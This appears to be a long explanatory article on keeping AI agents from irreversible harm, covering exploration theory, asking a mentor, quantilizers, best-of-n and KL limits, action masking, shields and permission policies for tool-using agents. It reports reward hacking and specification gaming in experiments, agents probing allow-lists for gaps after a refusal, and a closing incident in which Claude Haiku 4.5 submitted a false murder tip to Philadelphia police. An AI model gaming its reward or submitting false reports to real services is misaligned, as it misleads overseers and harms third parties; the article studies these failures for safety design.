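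If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself.

The proof uses an imaginary second environment. It matches the true one until the agent has carried out a certain plan one more time, and from then on it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience cannot rule this environment out, because the agent has not yet tried the plan again. If it stopped trying the plan, it would miss the maximum reward in the second environment and so would not be optimal in every environment. It therefore has to keep repeating every plan forever. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually.

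Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. For these agents, the event happens or stops being accessible on a regular share of occasions. They add that both results hold even without the No Heaven assumption for all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including one that uses Thompson sampling.

A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the goal of being optimal everywhere. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always earn half a point, or press a button that yields nothing at first but might start to give a full point at some unknown time. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance that the button will never yield anything. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if a try at step 100 fails, the chance that the button will ever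 yield a point drops to about 1%, and another try is not worth losing the half point. An agent that maximizes expected reward will then stop trying, so it may miss something good, but it will also avoid any dangers that further tries would have brought.

The theorem also does not bound how long the agent will last, and it implies no danger from an event that was never accessible. An agent with no means of payment can explore a shop forever without placing an order. In practice, the designer of a shopping agent should not rely on exploration to discover which irreversible actions are bad.

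### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action by asking someone instead of trying it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor choose the action whenever it explores, and it explores more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. The design is idealized because Mentee has to weigh every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

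In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the product of these probabilities across all rounds is the chance of finishing without one.

They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent has to guess in situations unlike any it has asked about, and the small risks of wrong guesses add up.

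The positive result needs more assumptions. One is local generalization, which means that advice given in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. Before acting, the agent finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to check its predictions. Under these conditions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

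Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with irreversible changes and no resets. The number of questions over T steps is at most proportional to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table shows what this means if all the other factors in the bound are set to 1.

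| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Increase in steps needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16-fold |
| 2 | 10% | 64-fold |
| 10 | 53% | 4 million-fold |
| 100 | 93% | 6 × 10⁶⁰-fold |

This is an upper bound, so an agent may need to ask far fewer questions. But a hundred numbers would describe a web page only crudely, and even with so few, the bound guarantees almost no independence. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

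The agent also has to judge similarity perfectly, which no current method can do. Two checkout pages may differ only in a line that reads "renews monthly", and an agent that considers them similar won't ask about the second one.

The guarantee depends on the mentor, because the agent learns to be only about as safe as the person it asks. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may never take certain dangerous series of actions, because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and yet fail to recognize the danger when someone else proposes them. A mentor who demonstrates the next step may therefore protect the agent better than one who only approves or rejects its proposals, which is what agents that make purchases usually ask users to do.

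### Copies of websites and live ones

Developers can make a web agent's mistakes reversible by training it on a copy of a shop's website. They run the copy on their own computers, with invented customers and payment cards, and restore the database after each episode. The agent can then place a thousand wrong orders and start afresh each time, as it does in the cliff walk. Plaut and colleagues argue that such training cannot be enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once deployed, and models often behave unpredictably in them.

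An online shop's pages are easier to copy than the consequences of buying from it. A copy can display "order confirmed", but no bank declines the card, no seller refuses the return and no parcel goes to a neighbor by mistake. A free trial becomes a paid subscription only if a developer programmed it to. The copy also stays the same when the real shop changes its checkout, and it has no pages that a dishonest seller designed to mislead agents.

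Worse, a copy can teach habits that are harmful on the real site. Suppose the confirmation page in the copy sometimes fails to load, and ordering twice isn't penalized. The agent will learn to press the order button again, because this helps whenever the first attempt failed, and more training on the copy would strengthen the habit. If the page stalls in 10% of real orders and half of those have gone through anyway, the agent will order twice in 5% of cases.

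Learning on the live site gives the agent accurate information, but the designer has to decide which actions it may explore there. Searching and reading are usually harmless, and an agent can normally empty a cart that it has filled. But some shops reserve items while they are in a cart, so an agent that fills hundreds of carts could keep customers from buying them. The agent should not pay, send messages, delete files or accept contracts at random unless someone has established that the action can be undone. A return policy is weak evidence that a purchase can be undone. A supervised test purchase and refund is better evidence, but it covers only one shop and one kind of product.

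A developer could combine the two by training a cautious policy on the copy and letting the agent improve on it in the live shop. This resembles SOOPER, but SOOPER's guarantee would not apply. The guarantee requires a known bound on how much the copy differs from the real shop, and nobody has such a bound for the web. It also requires that the cautious policy can take over at any point, but no policy can recover a payment that the seller refuses to refund. The cautious policy therefore has to take over before the payment, when the agent can still stop and ask the user.

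## Choosing at random among good actions instead of taking the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea of quantilizers in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer is an agent that, as a safety measure, picks at random from the best few percent of what a policy the designer trusts might do, instead of taking the single best action.

An agent's estimates of value always leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The harder an agent searches for the highest estimate, the more likely it is to find an action whose estimate is badly wrong.

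### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as one estimated from records of how careful shoppers buy groceries. The agent ranks the actions by estimated value and keeps those at the top until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. If the last action would take the total past q, the agent keeps only enough of its probability to reach q. It then divides the kept probabilities by q, so that they sum to 1, and draws one action from the resulting distribution.

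| Way of ordering | Careful shoppers | Estimated saving | Quantilizer, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual basket | 50% | 0 euros | 0% |
| Cheaper brands | 30% | 3 euros | 0% |
| Two shops | 15% | 6 euros | 50% |
| Coupon | 4% | 10 euros | 40% |
| Free trial with discount | 1% | 20 euros | 10% |

Suppose the free trial turns into a subscription that costs 100 euros, and the estimate doesn't include that cost. An agent that always takes the best-looking action accepts the trial every time. The quantilizer accepts it 10% of the time, and the careful shoppers 1% of the time.

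### The bound and its proof

Dividing by q is the only step that raises any action's probability, so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) for an action a is never more than D(a)/q. For any cost C(a) that is never negative, this gives

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a) C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) C(a) = E_D[C]/q.

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and the designer does not need to know which actions are costly. If disastrous actions have a cost of 1 and all others 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. So if the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million decisions and q is 1%, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If disasters are spread evenly through the ranking, the rate stays at one in a million.

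Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same guarantee. A guarantee that holds for every possible cost must hold for a cost that only one action incurs, so no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. The agent gets the highest estimated value by giving the best actions as much probability as this cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

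*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) derives a performance guarantee from the bound. If the harm left out of the estimates averages at most k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's true average performance is at least its estimated average minus k/q. In the grocery example, k is 1 euro.

| q | Chance of free trial | Average estimated saving | Largest average hidden cost | Guaranteed average |
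|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2% | 4.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 1% | 100% | 20 | 100 | −80 |

A designer could fill in the last three columns without suspecting the free trial, and would choose a q near 50%. But the choice depends on k, and a designer who guessed that k was 10 cents instead of 1 euro would choose a much smaller q and lose money.

### What the bound takes for granted

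The base distribution has to be safe, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted one would come from. It compares quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is safe as long as the heap is mostly sound. In practice, a designer would train a model to imitate careful people, and the model would make mistakes of its own. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions and the model does so once in ten thousand, a 1% quantilizer built on the model could cause one as often as once in a hundred decisions.

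A base distribution can also look safe because underestimates and overestimates of its actions' value cancel out. Suppose 90% of ordinary actions turn out 10 euros better than estimated and 10% turn out 90 euros worse. The average error is zero, but a 10% quantilizer could choose only from the bad tenth. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Carey finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee only if there is a limit on how much better than estimated an action can be. If the limit is on how much worse it can be, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

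The bound applies to an average, so it allows a rare catastrophe. It does rule out any action with zero probability under the base distribution, since zero divided by q is still zero. However, a language model that samples without truncation gives every command some probability, so a quantilizer that uses one as its base distribution rules out no commands.

Over repeated decisions, a quantilizer's protection can weaken much faster than it would if small risks simply added up. Suppose careful shoppers add an unplanned item at 10% of decisions, independently, and the household can't pay its rent if this happens six times in a row. Over six decisions, the shoppers have a one-in-a-million chance of causing this. If unplanned items rank highest, a 10% quantilizer that makes each decision separately adds one every time, and the rent goes unpaid. Over n separate decisions, a quantilizer can make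 a particular sequence up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely, which is a million times here, with q = 0.1 and n = 6.

If total harm is the sum of the harm from each action, and earlier actions do not change later situations, expected total harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps under an assumption of this kind. Otherwise, the agent can rank whole plans and draw one, which keeps the factor at 1/q for the entire episode. This leaves less room for improvement, because a factor of 100 spread evenly over 12 decisions is only about 1.5 per decision. The agent must also estimate how a whole plan will turn out before starting it, which is difficult on the live web.

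Another objection is that an agent that accepts good-enough results might get them by building or hiring an agent that maximizes. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom do this if the base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. This answer is weaker for an agent that imitates office workers who routinely hand tasks to software.

The inequality that limits harm also limits usefulness. If the base distribution produces a brilliant solution once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer produces it at most once in ten million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this point about a model that imitates good people, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

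### Trials in three simple games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a scoring rule that an agent could exploit. In the first, the agent should get a high pinball score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward but is rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a car should reach the finish quickly but is rewarded for being far to the right. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts per task, and neural networks learned to imitate the top fraction.

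Agents trained only to maximize the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. With q at 1%, the quantilizer clearly outperformed imitation of all the recordings on the hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applies. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, and the pinball network had very little to learn from, because the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games.

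An author at the research organization Forethought wrote in reply to a reader of its newsletter that how to train a quantilizer well is an open problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but leaves open how an agent could adjust its own cutoff while it learns.

### Taking the best of n samples

Developers can get a similar effect from an existing language model by sampling n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this as simpler than quantilization and almost as good. The chosen answer is one of the n samples, so it can do no more harm than all n combined, and its expected harm is therefore at most n times the model's average per answer. Best-of-100 has a worst-case factor of 100, the same as a 1% quantilizer. Drawing 1,000 samples and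 picking at random from the top ten also gives a factor of 100.

For the same factor, best-of-n gains less. In the grocery example, the average true saving, after the hidden cost, is 1.9 euros for best-of-2 and 2.8 for a 50% quantilizer. As n grows, the estimated saving keeps rising while the true one rises and then collapses:

| Samples | Average estimated saving | Average true saving |
|---|---|---|
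| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | −1.3 |
| 100 | 16.3 | −47.1 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Real quality may instead improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer who sees only the estimated scores cannot tell which pattern real quality is following.

### Limits on average divergence

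Many training methods penalize a policy for moving away from a base policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/D(a)),

which is zero when the two policies agree. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For any action that the new policy takes, the logarithm measures how much likelier that action has become, and KL averages this over everything the policy does. Another measure, the chi-squared divergence, averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm and subtracts 1, so it penalizes large increases more heavily.

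A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of 99. The table shows how often a disaster with a base rate of one in a million could happen under each limit, if the limit were just loose enough to permit that quantilizer.

| Limit on the new policy | Highest disaster rate it allows |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 99 | 1% |
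| KL divergence at most 4.6 nats | 38% |

KL is so permissive because it counts a huge increase in one action's probability only by its logarithm. Even a limit of 0.1 nats allows a disaster rate of about 1.2%, 12,000 times the base rate. Like quantilization, a finite KL limit does prevent the policy from taking any action that the base policy never takes.

A KL penalty also leads to a different selection rule. The best policy under it is a softmax weighted by a base policy, as in Lim and colleagues' method, with the penalty's weight, λ, as the temperature. In the grocery example with λ at 2, the free trial's weight grows by a factor of about 22,000, and the agent accepts the trial 95% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a method based on the chi-squared divergence instead. In the form described in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), this method multiplies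 each action's base probability by a factor proportional to its estimated value, and the agent would accept the trial about 8% of the time.

Hsu and colleagues argue that neither rule is always better. A cautious rule loses most of the benefit of sampling when only a few answers score near the maximum, while a bold rule is more likely to pick an overrated answer when many do. Their method estimates how each prompt's scores are spread near the top and moves between the two rules accordingly. It outperformed fixed rules in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference. These tests measure answer quality, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do something irreversible.

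### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL budget can fail completely when scores contain heavy-tailed errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof uses a policy that almost always copies the base policy but slightly raises the total probability of scores above some very high level t, to c/t for a fixed number c. Because these scores are at least t, they add at least c to the average, however rare they are. For example, suppose the chance that a base policy score exceeds t is 1/t², which gives an average of 2. If c is 10, raising that chance to 10/t makes the average at least 10.

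| Score level t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL divergence | New average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.001 | 22 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 22 |

The average score is eleven times the original in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Tightening the budget therefore does not stop the policy from exploiting the errors. If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the same change at t = 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats.

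If the extreme scores come from errors, the true value of what the policy does stays close to that of the base policy, so the theorem is mainly about wasted effort. Whether the rare exploited cases also do damage depends on what the agent does in them. A quantilizer would waste its effort too, because Kwa and colleagues show that picking only from outcomes above a very high score also leaves true value close to the base policy's when the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails. The quantilizer's bound on harm would still hold, since it does not depend on the distribution of scores.

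Kwa and colleagues tested two open models that score language-model answers and found that the scores had mostly light tails. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and gain only a few hundredths of a point. They add that a bounded or light-tailed score prevents this failure, but that bounding the reward is a poor solution for a stock-trading agent, which would then have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

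Even if errors in the score have light tails, selecting for high scores may not improve true value when the errors depend on that value. In one of their examples, the score has large random errors for ordinary outcomes and none for unusually good or bad ones. The errors average zero at every true value, but selecting the very highest scores brings no improvement because those scores all belong to ordinary outcomes with large positive errors. They suggest that some kind of dependence explains why optimizing a learned score too hard made real quality worse in earlier experiments.

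### When the base policy is an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question the base policy. A designer wants the agent to stay close to trusted people but can usually measure only how close it stays to a model that imitates them. A small KL divergence from the model does not guarantee a small one from the people, even if the model imitates them well. For example, if careful shoppers never accept a free trial and the model accepts one 0.5% of the time, an agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the shoppers.

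The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal imitator that learns by Bayesian reasoning has to consider every rule that fits its data, including "behave like a careful shopper until a checkout page first shows a green button, then always buy the most expensive item". If no page in the records has a green button, the records contain no evidence against this rule. If the rule takes 20 more bits to describe than careful shopping, the imitator gives it about a millionth as much weight. An agent that adopts the rule and follows it forever diverges from the imitator by at most 20 bits in total, or about 14 nats, and almost none of that comes after the switch. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

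A 1% quantilizer that ranked whole episodes would follow this rule in at most about one in ten thousand episodes, whereas an agent with a lifetime budget of 14 nats could follow it every time. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence over an episode instead of the amount per token.

One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. With a budget of 20 nats per episode for diverging from the base policy, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, and later ones used little. With 10 nats, the agent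 stayed silent some of the time. Another language model preferred the base policy's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They acknowledge that the systems were too weak to demonstrate the whole theorem. The theorem also proves only that harmful policies fit within the budget, so training may not find them. Replying to a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, a reader suggests that a penalty based on the true trusted policy should work, but concedes that nobody can implement one.

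Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, no action has a higher probability than the trusted person would give it, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The same would hold for a cap on how much any action's probability may grow. The exact method requires an impossible amount of computation, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a small set of models when a catastrophe is possible.

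### Safety against performance

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one. The user sets a risk tolerance, and the method uses records of the safe policy to calculate how aggressively the new policy can act within that tolerance. The guarantee holds with finite data and requires no tuning. In experiments that included question answering and designing biological molecules, the method allowed safe exploration from the start of deployment and sometimes improved performance.

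*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) is skeptical of the general strategy of making an agent optimize less hard. It predicts that this would restrict the agent's planning everywhere and reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favorable to training an agent only on short-term results, using a person's approval in place of later results. This discourages elaborate schemes without limiting how well the agent performs each step.

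The objection is weaker if the designer restricts only a few decisions. A shopping agent could search for low prices without restriction and draw at random only when it chooses which order to place. It can propose a hundred orders and discard 99 without spending anything. But if one proposal in a million would empty the user's bank account, the agent might still pick it once in ten thousand purchases.

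## Lists of allowed actions and the outcomes they let through

Software can refuse to execute any ruinous order that a designer can describe in advance. If an agent's payment software rejects every order above 200 euros, the agent has no chance of placing a 5,000-euro order, no matter how many purchases it makes. This rule limits the policy's support, which is the set of actions the policy could ever take. A sure limit depends only on the support, so forbidding actions is the most direct way to enforce one. This works as long as the forbidden actions include all those that can cause the harm.

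### Removing actions from the draw

The simplest method is masking. Before each draw, the software removes the forbidden actions, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and samples from what is left. An allowed action a then has probability

P_masked(a) = P(a) / (total probability of all allowed actions),

and a forbidden one has probability zero. If buying is forbidden at temperature 1, the grocery agent's chance of asking rises from 87.6% to 88.1%, and its chance of filling the cart from 11.8% to 11.9%. The relative odds of the two allowed actions do not change, so the agent keeps its variety and can go on exploring within the list.

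Top-p truncation also removes actions and rescales the remaining probabilities, but it chooses what to remove by how improbable each action is, not by whether it is allowed. A penalty lowers a forbidden action's score, but the agent can still select that action. The table shows how often the agent buys at temperature 1 on an ordinary page and on the confusing page described earlier, where the scores for asking and buying are reversed.

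| Method | Ordinary page | Confusing page |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.6% | 87.6% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0% | 88.1% |
| Penalty of 10 points on buying | 0.00003% | 0.03% |
| Mask on buying | 0% | 0% |

The penalty works well here, but a page that raised the score for buying by another 10 points would cancel it. With the mask, the software discards the forbidden action whatever its score. However, the confusing page still misleads the masked agent, which now fills the cart 95% of the time on that page, and the mask does not prevent that.

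A list of allowed actions also has to include one the agent can always take, such as stopping and reporting to the user. Otherwise, if a page offers only forbidden actions, the software has no allowed actions whose probabilities it can rescale.

Language models add a complication because they write commands one token at a time. The software can mask tokens, blocking any that cannot lead to an allowed command, or it can wait for the whole command and draw again if the command is forbidden. Both methods prevent every forbidden command, but they give the allowed ones different probabilities. Suppose a model asks a question 40% of the time and starts a command to add an item to the cart 60% of the time. Nine in ten of those commands would add wine, which the list forbids, and the rest would add eggs. If the software rejects whole commands, the agent adds eggs 13% of the time. If it masks tokens,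 the agent adds eggs 60% of the time, because the model starts a cart command just as often but can only complete it with eggs. Masking can therefore make a rare action common, which matters if that action is allowed but not entirely safe.

### Learning with the limit in place

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, define safety as a limit on support instead of a cost. A rule g(s, a) equals 1 if action a is permissible in situation s and 0 if it is not. This gives a safe set for each situation,

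A_safe(s) = {a : g(s, a) = 1},

and a policy is valid only if its support lies inside the safe set in every situation.

The system consists of a learner and a Guardian. The learner pursues reward and may propose any action. The Guardian executes the safe action closest to the proposal, measured by squared distance, so a proposal that is already safe goes through unchanged. If a motor may use at most 5 units of torque and the learner proposes 7, the Guardian applies 5.

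Cai and colleagues' system also calculates values only over safe actions, using the same rescaling that a mask uses. An ordinary learner also counts actions that the software would block, so a shopping agent might keep returning to the checkout page because buying looks valuable, although it can never buy. Cai and colleagues prove that each full update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, where γ is the discount factor. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single set of values, the correct one for an agent limited to safe actions.

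The Guardian was compared with other safeguards on five Atari video games. The mask in the table blocks unsafe actions but does not change the value estimates. The classifier shield uses a trained model to classify actions as safe or unsafe.

| Game | No guard | Mask only | Lagrange multiplier | Classifier shield | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,894 | 2,150 | 2,450 | 2,760 | 3,062 |
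| MsPacman | 3,124 | 3,427 | 3,946 | 3,851 | 4,686 |
| Qbert | 10,217 | 12,386 | 12,864 | 13,217 | 14,627 |
| BankHeist | 473 | 613 | 846 | 937 | 1,346 |
| Hero | 6,146 | 6,182 | 6,421 | 6,372 | 6,872 |

The mask alone raised scores by 1% to 30%, and the Guardian raised them by 12% to 185%. In a separate test on six games, removing only the restriction on value estimates lowered the score in every game. On Breakout and Qbert, scores were slightly lower than with no Guardian, which suggests that blocking actions can lower scores if the agent still plans to take them.

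Safety probably improved scores because an unsafe move in these games tends to lose the agent a life and the chance to score. A shopping agent gets no such benefit, since the forbidden purchase may be what the user wanted. The scores also depend heavily on the setup. In another comparison in the same paper, the full system scored 7,245 on Seaquest.

In tests that started from dangerous situations, the agent trained with the Guardian lasted a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for the classifier shield. Any violation by the Guardian-trained agent is surprising, because an agent that never leaves its safe set cannot break the rule that defines the set. Either the test results included harms that the rule did not cover, or the agent ran without the Guardian's full protection.

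### Checking each proposed action

The Guardian is a kind of shield, a separate component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The simplest shields compare the action with a fixed rule. Others use a model of the environment to predict where the action leads, and block it if the agent might then have no safe way to continue. For example, clicking "continue" in an online shop might open a page on which every button charges the card. A rule against purchases would allow the click because the click itself buys nothing. A shield with an accurate model of the shop would block it, but nobody has such a model for every shop on the live web.

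A shield that relies on a trained classifier does not provide a guaranteed limit. If the agent proposes an unwanted order in 0.6% of its decisions and the classifier misses 1% of those orders, about six get through in every 100,000 decisions.

A disallowed torque of 7 can be replaced with the closest allowed value, 5, but commands have no natural distance between them. The nearest allowed action may also be unwanted. If the agent tries to order ten cartons of eggs and the limit is two, the nearest allowed order is two cartons, but the user may have wanted none. Blocking the order and asking the user is safer.

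A shield can also make the agent draw again. If the policy stays the same, redrawing until an allowed action comes up gives exactly the masked probabilities. On the confusing page this takes about eight draws on average, because buying comes up so often. But a language-model agent usually reads the refusal before its next attempt, which changes its policy. It may ask the user what to do, or it may look for another allowed way to reach the same goal, which makes it more likely to find a gap in the list.

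### Permissions for language-model agents

Agents built on language models act through tools, which are functions that other software runs for them, so the designer can check actions when the agent calls a tool. *Agentao* (2026) presents software for running such agents. Its decision function takes the tool, the tool's arguments, the current state and the policy, and returns allow, deny or ask for confirmation. Some hard prohibitions come before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission written later cannot override them.

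The coarsest limits allow or block whole tools or websites. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for agents, describes permissions based on an agent's role, and whitelists and blacklists that stop it from sending requests to unapproved domains. A grocery agent could have access to two shops and no email. But these limits don't control how the agent uses a permitted tool. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money, where the model can enter any recipient once the tool is on the list.

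Limits on arguments close part of this gap. *Trident* (2026) describes a company whose agent may pay at most $5,000, and only to a vendor on file, such as Starbucks. Twenty permitted payments could still add up to $100,000, because the limit applies to each payment rather than to the total. ToolFence also keeps calls within budgets and checks where a sensitive value came from. For example, the agent might be allowed to use an account number that the user typed, but not one that it found on a web page.

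Rules can also cover the order of calls. A Trident policy is a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each transition names a tool and a condition on its arguments, and the software allows a call only if some transition permits it. A simple policy of this kind for the grocery agent might look like this:

| Current state | Permitted call | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
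| Comparing | Search | Product is on the user's list | Comparing |
| Comparing | Fill cart | Total is at most 40 euros | Ready |
| Ready | Ask user | Question shows the cart and total | Approved, if the user agrees |
| Approved | Place order | Same cart, total and saved address | Finished |
| Finished | None | | |

The agent can place at most one order, because the only transition that allows an order leads to a state with no permitted calls. The software blocks every attempt to place a second one. The agent's searches can still be random, since the policy allows any number of them in any sequence.

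*PolicyGuide* (2026) similarly blocks every tool that changes data until the agent has met the conditions in a written policy. A language model, instructed not to add conditions of its own, decides whether tool results confirm the required facts. The block always holds until the model lifts it, but the model can lift it by mistake, so the protection is only as reliable as the model's judgment.

### Who writes the rules

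A list that covers every task an agent might do has to be broad. The policy for the company in *Trident* lets the agent read and send email, manage a calendar, share files and make payments, which is far more than it needs to book a meeting. Trident narrows the policy for each task. An administrator writes a root policy in advance, and a language model writes a tighter ceiling from the user's request. The agent can exceed the ceiling with approval, but it can never exceed the root policy. If the model misreads a request to order lunch and permits payments, the worst single payment the root policy allows is $5,000 to a known vendor.

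Other designs also let a model write the narrower permissions. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes a component that picks the tools a task requires, restricts their arguments and permits the trusted websites that the request mentions. ToolFence's rule-writing model receives only the user's request and a reviewed description of the tools, so a malicious web page cannot influence the rules. A vague request can still produce loose rules.

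In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), whoever is responsible for the data (the owner) sets the upper limit on what agents may do. Each agent's own policy can only narrow that limit, so an error in that policy can never permit more than the owner does. The checks run outside the agent and cover both the request and the returned data. The agent cannot choose its policy or pretend to be another agent. The guarantee assumes that the owner described the intended limit accurately.

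Fixed rules are fast, but someone has to maintain them. *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies, such as "destructive actions require explicit user confirmation", into fixed checks on tool calls. It compares these checks with an earlier system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every call that changes data. In 250 simulated airline conversations, that system made 347 extra model calls and took 74% longer on average. A fixed check takes microseconds and needs no model, but it reproduces any gap or mistake in the written policy. Someone also has to decide which actions are "destructive" before the software can check for them.

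*If Agents Were Angels* measures both forbidden effects and useful work completed, because a count of blocked calls is not enough to judge such systems. A hundred blocked calls could be attempted thefts or attempts to read a menu, and a system that blocks everything prevents all harm but completes no tasks.

### The same action on two pages

A list restricts actions, but the harm comes from what an action leads to. Submitting a form does nothing on a practice page, but on a police tip line it can waste investigators' time and distress a victim's family. In the formal version, the rule g(s, a) depends on the full situation s. Real software receives only part of that information, perhaps a tool name, a web address and some text. If it receives the same information in a harmless situation and a harmful one, any rule must allow the action in both or forbid it in both.

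In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, then submitted the form.

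The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay unacceptable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's view that Claude appeared to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, and it makes the case more useful for judging lists of allowed actions, because it shows that an agent can send a false tip without any bad intention if its task calls for an example and the form is real.

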